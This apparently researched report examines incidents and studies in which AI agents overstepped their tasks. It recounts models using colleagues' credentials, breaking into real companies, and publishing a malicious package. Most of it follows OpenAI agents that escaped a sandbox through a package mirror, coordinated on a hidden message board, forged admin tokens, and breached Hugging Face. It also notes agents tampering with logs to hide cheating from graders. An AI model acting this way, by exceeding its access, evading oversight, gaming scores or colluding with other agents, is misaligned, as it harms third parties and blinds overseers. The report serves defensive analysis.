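In another exercise, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials the application had left exposed. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after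 it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. In its simulated environment, the model read instructions for employees to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. After the model published the package, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

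Here an agent did what people who publish malicious packages do, and a one-day cooldown would have skipped its package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them and so can't use a cooldown. Cooldowns are useful to everyone else because companies like the one whose credentials leaked do this inspection.

McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, makes a similar argument about all three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed. The models got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and other common weaknesses, so the controls that stop a human intruder would have stopped them too. This seems right for the organizations under attack, but it is less helpful to whoever operates the agent. Cooldowns and package scanners protect people who install packages but don't stop an agent from publishing one.

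#### Did the models believe it was a simulation?

Anthropic now attributes the models' behavior in these incidents to biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation.

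Most of the evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed each piece of output from that run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but no less likely to proceed. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet.

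Another experiment tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. Many agents get their rules only once, at the start of a session, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. However, the replays all began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they may understate how often the model would stop if it started fresh.

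In a simulated reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor runs as they happen and to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted scope. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a claim about the environment no longer restrains an agent that has found it to be false.

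### How often do agents use credentials that nobody gave them?

In the most direct measurement, Lim and Neo tested whether agents in continued coding sessions would use a colleague's credential. The user asks the agent to upload its work and open a pull request. The agent's own credential doesn't work, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model.

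DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one session, it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway, and opened the pull request under the colleague's name. The simulated user objected and asked whether the model could close the request. It then used the colleague's account again to close it.

These rates are far lower than the 87 to 94% of sessions in which the same models tried to get around a read-only file. Models may be less likely to misuse another person's account than to bypass a file setting. But part of the difference comes from the test, because in several sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. The rate among agents that saw it must be higher than the published rate.

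Qu and colleagues measured an earlier step, in which an agent gathers credentials without necessarily using them. Their benchmark of 500 harmless tasks has 30 on what they call credential hoarding, such as searching a user's command history for passwords. The rates differed by product:

| Product | Runs with credential hoarding |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26.7% |
| Codex CLI | 16.7% |
| OpenHands | 10.0% |
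| Gemini CLI | 9.3% |

The ranking is not reliable because it is based on only thirty tasks and the products did not all run the same models. The full benchmark gives better evidence that the harness matters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both harnesses, agents overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a dead link or a refused permission. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something they rated as unsafe at medium or high severity. Agents did not mention about half of these actions in their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers used the same method and found only one unsafe action of medium severity and none of high. This is good evidence that the errors caused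 the behavior.

Two of the error scenarios involved a local file that the agent lacked permission to read. Agents running GPT-5 raised their own privileges 66 times in 144 such runs. Some users would have approved of this, since the user had asked for the file's contents and, in at least one scenario, the machine granted administrator rights without a password. In another run, an agent used its administrator rights to print everything in its environment, including the researchers' OpenAI key, and few users would have approved of that.

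*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by breaking a stated rule, for example by reusing credentials it has found. Eight models broke the rules in 13% to 66% of runs. In 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model, the violation is certain because the agent returned a secret it could get only by breaking a rule. A model acting as judge identified the other violations. Caldwell and colleagues treat the totals as an upper limit on how often agents would break the rules if an honest route existed. Greater ability did not always mean more violations. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no rules, but broke the rules much less often when there were.

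### How common is this in ordinary use?

In the documented cases, the agent's task was blocked and it could reach something that might unblock it, such as a stray token, a flaw in a sandbox or an open internet connection. These cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens to people who use coding agents for everyday work, because most come from tests in which someone had told the agent to attack a computer. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely without that instruction, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The six bad runs in 141,006 don't give a usable rate either, because the total includes runs in properly sealed environments, where the agent had no way to reach a real company.

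PocketOS is the exception, since its agent was doing routine work for a small business. The case became public because the founder wrote about it. If an agent uses the wrong token but finishes the job without damage, the company may never notice, let alone publish. AI developers have found milder cases by monitoring their own staff's use of agents. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job running.

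How often agents take credentials in ordinary use depends on how often they get stuck, how often a usable credential is within reach when they do, and how often they then take it. The experiments estimate only the last of these, because the researchers set up the obstacle and the credential themselves. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, and in 1% of them the agent's credential fails while someone else's is within reach. At Lim and Neo's rates, an agent would use the wrong person's credential between one and six times a month. The 1% is invented for the example, and there seems to be no published measurement of the real figure.

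## What happened when a package mirror was the agents' only permitted route?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and spent more than two days inside its production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. OpenAI was testing the agents in an isolated environment that relied on a common defense against malicious packages. The agents couldn't contact public registries and had to install software from an internal package mirror, and they got out through that mirror.

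### The test environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container, an isolated space with tools such as a command shell, Python and a package installer. The containers had no direct internet access. Some research workloads could read web pages through a controlled cache, but for others the package mirror was the only permitted outside connection.

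The mirror was JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. A mirror fetches public packages for its users, so it has internet access that they lack, and it keeps files that all of them can read. This setup works well against a malicious package, because an install script has no direct connection for sending out stolen keys. But it depends on the programs that use the mirror not attacking it.

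OpenAI also gave many workloads the same credential for the mirror, so agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an account on a service that stored files.

### Notes on the mirror

The first problems came from tasks that the agents had no permitted way to finish. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files through server-side request forgery, an attack in which someone with little access gets a server with more access to make a connection for them. The attack failed, but while attempting it the agent discovered that it could write a file to the mirror.

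Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own requests and answers, until the mirror served as a message board. The shared credential already allowed agents to write files and read each other's, so none of this required a software flaw.

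By May 26, agents had made the mirror fetch outside content, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which had web access through the cache, found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed publicly. They used tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation run.

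According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training an experimental model designed to be highly persistent on June 11. That model also had access to the mirror and the messages earlier agents had left there. It was later responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### The compromise OpenAI found on July 5

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a zero-day in how the mirror renewed access tokens. They started with the shared credential and obtained administrator rights. They then created their own administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the mirror.

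The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, which were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other systems. Even so, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept using the mirror for another week, until their activity overloaded it and took it down late on July 4.

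This outage led OpenAI to discover the compromise. While restoring the mirror on July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and the plugins. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt mirror came online early on July 6. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the flawed functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

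These repairs would have been sensible after a break-in by an outsider. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate that agents were cooperating through the mirror, even though the responders on June 27 had seen the message board. So OpenAI repaired the mirror and gave it back to agents that still had the same reasons to attack it.

### A new route on July 8

On July 6, the repairs blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror. But at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the mirror came back online, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page.

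Agents also set up a new message board that day, writing their messages in folder names instead of files. Willison notes that the part of the mirror they used didn't require a login, so revoking the shared credential didn't affect it. OpenAI adds that these agents ran on a model that had trained while the old board and route to the internet existed. Rebuilding the mirror had removed the earlier messages but not what the model had learned from using them.

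On July 9, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound filter blocked it. The agent then exploited the mirror, which had its own route to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best counts of the agents involved. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents OpenAI launched therefore took no part, but more than 90%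 of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in.

### From public credentials to Hugging Face's servers

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tests. Before attacking it, they gathered outside resources that other people had left unprotected:

- **A place to run commands.** A customer of the cloud company Modal had put an application for CyberGym, a related cybersecurity benchmark, on the open internet without requiring a login. From July 9, agents ran commands there, outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was not affected.
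- **A place to store files.** In a public archive of leaked text, agents found a login for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used the account to hold stolen credentials, attack code and other data.
- **Access to Hugging Face.** On July 10, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. It posted them on the message board, where agents in other evaluations could pick them up.

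Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, by OpenAI's count, its models had broken into four accounts across four services.

The user tokens let agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. The tokens alone didn't give access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing and made a server return its own files, including production credentials. About eleven hours later, agents used a different flaw to run commands on one of these servers.

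After that, the agents didn't need to contact the servers directly. They wrote commands into a public Hugging Face dataset, and the compromised servers checked it every five seconds and uploaded their results to it. As with the Shai-Hulud worms, which post stolen secrets on GitHub, the traffic went to a service that the affected machines had ordinary reasons to use.

Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first server, they had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that Hugging Face manages together. They also used stolen credentials to join the CyberGym machine to Hugging Face's private network, bypassing the network restrictions around the company's source code. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file.

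On July 13, agents modified a private source repository and proposed the change for review, which automatically started the project's build process. This could have started a supply chain attack on Hugging Face's users, but the build only contacted an outside address to prove that it had run, and nothing from it reached a release. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

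Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. The total includes only actions the company could recover, largely from logs on the CyberGym machine. Forlini notes that most of the actions failed. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its creator. The two began in similar ways, but a worm's methods are built in, whereas these agents could try thousands of things and share the few that worked.

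### Two supply chain attacks on the mirror

While some agents were looking for a way into Hugging Face, others were attacking OpenAI's internal software supply. A container image is a bundle of files from which a container starts. Machines usually request an image by name, and the mirror returns the copy stored under that name. On July 9, an agent began exploiting a zero-day that made the mirror fetch an image agents had placed in the Organization 1 account and store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

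The agent wanted the target machine in its own test to start from this image. It could then have run commands on the target and completed its task without finding the intended flaw. But any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the false one and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the mirror worked, and found no evidence that any machine downloaded or ran the false image.

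Defenses on a public registry can't stop a substitution like this, because the false copy has the trusted name only inside the company. A cooldown on the mirror wouldn't reliably help if an attacker can change what the mirror stores. Checking the image on the requesting machine should work better. If the machine already has the expected image's hash, much as a lockfile records a package's hash, it can reject a substitute even if it has the trusted name.

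On July 13, agents attacked the mirror by uploading a malicious package written in Ruby to the Organization 1 account and having the mirror fetch it. The mirror processed the package's data unsafely, which let the agents run code on the mirror itself. They stole the key that signs administrator tokens and so regained the rights they had lost on July 5. Developers rely on a mirror to keep out malicious packages, but the mirror has to read those packages, and they can compromise it before they reach a developer.

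### How each company found out

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and this process connected several signals that pointed to a compromise. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, almost 58 hours after the first server returned its credentials. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

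When Hugging Face began analyzing the attack, commercial AI models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about attack code from an attacker's. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

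Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI's own discovery began with other activity on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the mirror. Over the next few hours, agents moved through OpenAI's research infrastructure. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. About four hours after the alert, they used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of the machine running the mirror. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found the signing key and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, and used them to gain administrator access again.

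OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had also seen the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI thus learned that its models had carried out the attack it had read about four days earlier.

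### Which steps needed a zero-day?

It would be easy to conclude that an unlucky series of unknown flaws defeated an otherwise sound design. Some of the most important steps, however, didn't depend on any flaw in the mirror's software:

| Step | What the agents relied on | Zero-day in the mirror? |
|---|---|---|
| First message board, May | A shared credential and a service they could write to | No |
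| Administrator rights, June 26 | The shared credential and a flaw in token renewal | Yes |
| New message board, July 8 | Permission to create folders | No |
| Internet access, July 9 | A flaw that let agents send requests through the mirror | Yes |
| Use of outside accounts, July 9 to 13 | Credentials that other people had exposed | No |
| Entry into Hugging Face, July 11 | Exposed user tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's data processing | No |
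| False container image, from July 9 | A flaw in image storage and the Organization 1 account | Yes |
| Administrator rights, July 13 | A malicious package and a flaw in how the mirror read it | Yes |

The zero-days gave the agents internet access and control of the mirror. The message board made each discovery available to hundreds of other agents, so an agent starting a new task could use a credential or technique that another had spent days finding. Giving each run its own credential and a separate, read-only view of the mirror would probably have prevented this sharing, or at least made it much harder. These measures might not have prevented the escape, since a single agent could still have found a flaw in a service that fetches packages on demand. A mirror filled in advance by an administrator, with no internet connection, would have closed that route, but agents couldn't have installed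 anything the administrator hadn't foreseen.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that fixing flaws quickly has become essential now that AI models can find them. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one new version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Quick fixes protect Artifactory's other customers, but they could not have protected OpenAI from a flaw that its agents were the first to find. They would have helped with the Linux flaw used on July 19, which was already public.

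### Why did the agents go so far?

Many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the benchmark's creators acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If that share counts each task once, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

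Agents with unsolved tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join it. The figures can't fully separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time, but both are reasons to let an agent stop and report that it can't finish.

Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on. The sharing of unauthorized information between agents also became more serious over that run.

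#### Were they after the answers?

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test solutions. Consistent with this, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions, according to the company's summary, which Schneier reproduces. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

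METR disagrees about the main motive and concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. A model passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden piece of text, and within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate that text for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they didn't simply submit it. They hoped to learn more about that check from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scorer performed no such check, and the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

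METR's explanation is better supported because its investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands. Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a solution. However, the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and METR used other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyze much of the material.

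In neither explanation did the agents intend to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

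The difference in motive matters when deciding what to protect. A company that hosts answer keys can expect someone to want them, but it is much harder to foresee an attack by agents looking for hints about how another company grades its tests.

### How unusual were the conditions?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and several conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents had been told to exploit software, and some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. The main model was a research prototype, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The evaluations also lacked Codex's instructions and automatic review. According to OpenAI's preliminary tests, these would have made such behavior much rarer and easier to catch.

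Besides the prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without its usual safeguards. OpenAI released a version of that model to the public the same month. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that others had developed and ran code on another Hugging Face server. It got no further into the cluster because the server's credential lacked the necessary permissions.

The events in May are harder to explain by the test itself, because the agents that first attacked the mirror and first left notes on it were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein file. Nobody had asked them to break into anything. They were experimental models in training, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same. But it does suggest that a company shouldn't assume an agent with a harmless task won't test the limits of its environment.

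Nearly everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI, because METR focused on the week of the attack. OpenAI also decided what non-public information METR could publish. However, METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI began repairs on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym from running, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas on the mirror that the agents had used for messages. It then cut the research containers off from Artifactory altogether. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.

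OpenAI is also redesigning the environment on the assumption that any single part may fail. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the underlying computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. The sandbox and the wider cluster have independent network restrictions, so an agent that gets past the first set still faces the second. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out, as the mirror did.

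Other changes address the warnings that OpenAI missed. It has expanded automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation that caused the June 27 alert, unless someone had dismissed the alert as false. OpenAI is also defining who has authority to stop a run, and changing its training to discourage agents from getting around restrictions.

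These repairs go much further than those of July 5, which mainly addressed one flaw and one credential. Some risk remains because high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service when a task requires it. Like the mirror, this service stores outside content for agents that have no direct internet connection, and a flaw in it could give them one. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly to find such flaws before an agent under evaluation does.

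## How does a task-driven agent differ from malicious code as an adversary?

A threat model describes what an adversary is after, what it can do and where it starts. The table compares a typical malicious package with a coding agent that oversteps while doing its user's task.

| | Malicious package | Overstepping coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behavior | An attacker wrote it before the infection | The model composes it during the task |
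| Same on every machine? | Mostly | No, it varies with the task, the project and the errors |
| Access | Gets in by deception and has no legitimate need for access | The user invites it in, and it needs access to work |
| When blocked | Tries any fallbacks its author included, then fails | Reads the error, then asks, gives up or tries something else |
| Goal | Secrets, money or further spread | A finished task or a passing score |
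| Outside operator | Usually needs someone to collect and use what it steals | Needs none, but can't act without a running model |
| Documentation and new flaws | Limited to what its author knew | Can read documentation, and the strongest models can find unknown flaws |
| Cooperation between copies | Copies spread but don't learn from one another | Copies can share discoveries if they have somewhere to write |

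### Who wrote the behavior, and when

A researcher can read a malicious package's code and work out much of what it will do on other machines. But an agent's commands don't exist until the model writes them, and each depends on the output of the last.

Training shapes an agent's habits in advance, for example by rewarding it for getting around obstacles, as happened at OpenAI. But those habits aren't enough to predict which commands the agent will run on a particular laptop.

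Malware can also change its behavior after it is installed. The Tensorlake worm contacts its author's server, and malware that downloads new code can do things that nobody could have found in the original package. Someone still has to write the new code, but AI is making that faster. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar of Sophos describes an attacker whom the company's analysts caught using a dozen AI agents to test ways past security software. The work produced nearly 80 modules in days instead of weeks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI-powered malware highly likely, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The differences between the table's two columns will probably shrink.

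### Access, obstacles and goals

A victim loses nothing by cutting off a malicious package, because nobody wanted it to have access, but cutting off an agent may end the work it was doing. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces many weaknesses of coding agents to products treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile. The paper checks agents against 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and finds 65 missing, most of them protections.

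An agent may not need much ingenuity to get past an obstacle. In tests of command-line agents, Li and colleagues found that the harness checked permissions separately in each tool, so a change that the file tool refused could still be made through the command shell. The tests did not measure how often agents do this.

A worm takes every secret it can find, since its operator can sort through them later. An overstepping agent has no use for a secret that doesn't help with its task, so most of the secrets on a laptop are probably in less danger from it. But nobody can say beforehand which ones will help.

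Agents may also be easier to notice than human intruders. McKerchar observes that the Hugging Face attack was conspicuous, and argues that nothing in coding-based training rewards a model for avoiding detection. OpenAI's review partly contradicts this, finding that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the observed attempts changed the records that OpenAI's graders and monitors see, and there was little sign that models tried to fool human reviewers. An agent with its own aims would have much more reason to hide, and in that respect would be more like a dishonest employee than anything in the table.

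### Operators, new flaws and cooperation

Malware usually needs a channel to send stolen credentials to its operator. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need one, because the damage was complete as soon as the hosting company carried out its deletion request.

The agents at OpenAI also used knowledge that nobody had built into them. On July 19 they looked up a published attack on a known Linux flaw and adapted it until it worked on their own machine. A worm's author could have adapted it the same way, but only after learning about that machine.

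Besides leaving notes, those agents developed a protocol for sorting messages, writing to one another directly and resolving conflicts between their actions. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which models work together through an official tool. Such cooperation matters more to a company running thousands of agents on shared infrastructure than to a developer running one on a laptop.

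### One laptop, one token

Suppose a developer's laptop holds a cloud token that can update the company's website.

A worm arrives in an infected package, whose install script looks in the usual place for cloud tokens, finds this one and posts it to a public repository. The script doesn't need to determine what the token is for, because the attacker can test it later. If the developer had kept the token somewhere unusual, the worm might have missed it. If a filter had stopped the upload, the worm could only have tried whatever second route its author had included. Another company may well have reported the package that morning, because the worm did much the same thing there.

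Now suppose no package is infected, and the developer asks a coding agent to deploy a new version of the website. The agent uses the same token, as the developer intended. The deployment fails because the new version needs a change to the network settings, which the token doesn't permit. The error message names the missing permission.

A careful agent stops and tells the developer. An agent that oversteps might read the cloud provider's documentation to learn which accounts have that permission, then use an administrator's token left in an old project folder. It might instead edit the company's build process, which has broader rights than the developer. Or it might change the website so that the site no longer needs the new setting, which would probably please the developer.

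Much of the behavior that would expose the worm looks normal when the agent does it. The agent is supposed to read the token, it connects to the company's own cloud provider, and it sends no secrets to outsiders. A published report of the incident would give the next company little to search for, because that company's agent will encounter a different error with different credentials within reach. But removing the old administrator's token would have kept both the agent and the worm from using it.

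### The arithmetic of persistence

A control that stops nearly every attempt can still be a poor defense against an adversary that makes many different ones. Suppose a sandbox stops each distinct attempt to get out 99% of the time, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

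1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

If a sandbox stops fixed code once, it will stop the same code every time, unless something on the machine changes. Malware makes up for this by reaching many machines. A worm whose single method works on 1% of machines will infect about 100 of the 10,000 it reaches. Each owner has a 99% chance of escaping infection, but the owner of a machine with a persistent agent on it can't rely on those odds.

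Attempts are not fully independent, because they often fail for a shared reason. If a token lacks a permission, every command that needs the token to grant it will fail, however the agent writes the command. Suppose that nine sandboxes in ten have no hole the agent can find, and that in the tenth each attempt works 10% of the time. The average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, as before. But the chance of escape after 500 attempts is now only about 10%, because the agent can never escape the other nine sandboxes.

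The idealization can also be wrong in the other direction, because an agent can learn from its failures and may do better on later attempts. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computation.

Adding a second control greatly reduces an agent's chance of success if the agent must beat both controls at once, but barely reduces it if the agent can beat them one at a time. If each control independently stops 99% of attempts, an attempt that must beat both works once in 10,000 times, and the probability that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed is about 5%. But if an agent that beats the first control can keep its position and start on the second, it needs only two successes among its 500 attempts, and the probability rises to about 96%.

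OpenAI's agents were often in the second situation, because their administrator accounts and message board preserved each success for later agents. Defenders can remove this accumulated progress by discarding the sandbox after every run and preventing runs from leaving anything for one another. Doing so may help as much as adding another layer of defense.

### What a defender can do to an agent but not to a worm

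An operator can give an agent instructions, and they make a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face compromise, using the instructions and harness of a released product could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. McKerchar prefers fixed technical controls wherever possible, but counts instructions and a model's own guardrails as a useful extra layer. That seems right, because an instruction makes an agent less likely to look for a way around a barrier but doesn't strengthen the barrier itself.

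An operator can also interrupt an agent, which can't choose another step once the model stops running, but processes the agent has already started may continue. Li and colleagues found that a harness could report a background task as stopped while its process was still running. Anyone who stops an agent in an emergency therefore needs to check the machine as well as the agent's display.

Developers can retrain a model after it misbehaves, but the results so far are mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the incident, and its safety overview reports that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because retraining may improve behavior in most situations but not all. OpenAI's *GPT-6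 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The greatest advantage for defenders is that an agent is usually harmless. A worm tries to steal from every machine it reaches, whereas most agent sessions consist of the work somebody asked for. A company can accept some risk from an agent in exchange for that work, but it has no reason to accept any from a worm.

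### How capable an adversary should a defender assume?

The best current evidence comes from Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier test network.

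GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its test networks.

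In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have beaten that trend.

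The Zero Energy runs were easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with them. The head start is less of a limitation when applying the results to coding agents, because an agent on a developer's machine already starts inside the network.

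Tests on real products give a more modest picture. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol concrete attack goals against real software and hardware. As Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports, the newer model did much better at three levels of difficulty, but neither model solved any task at the highest level:

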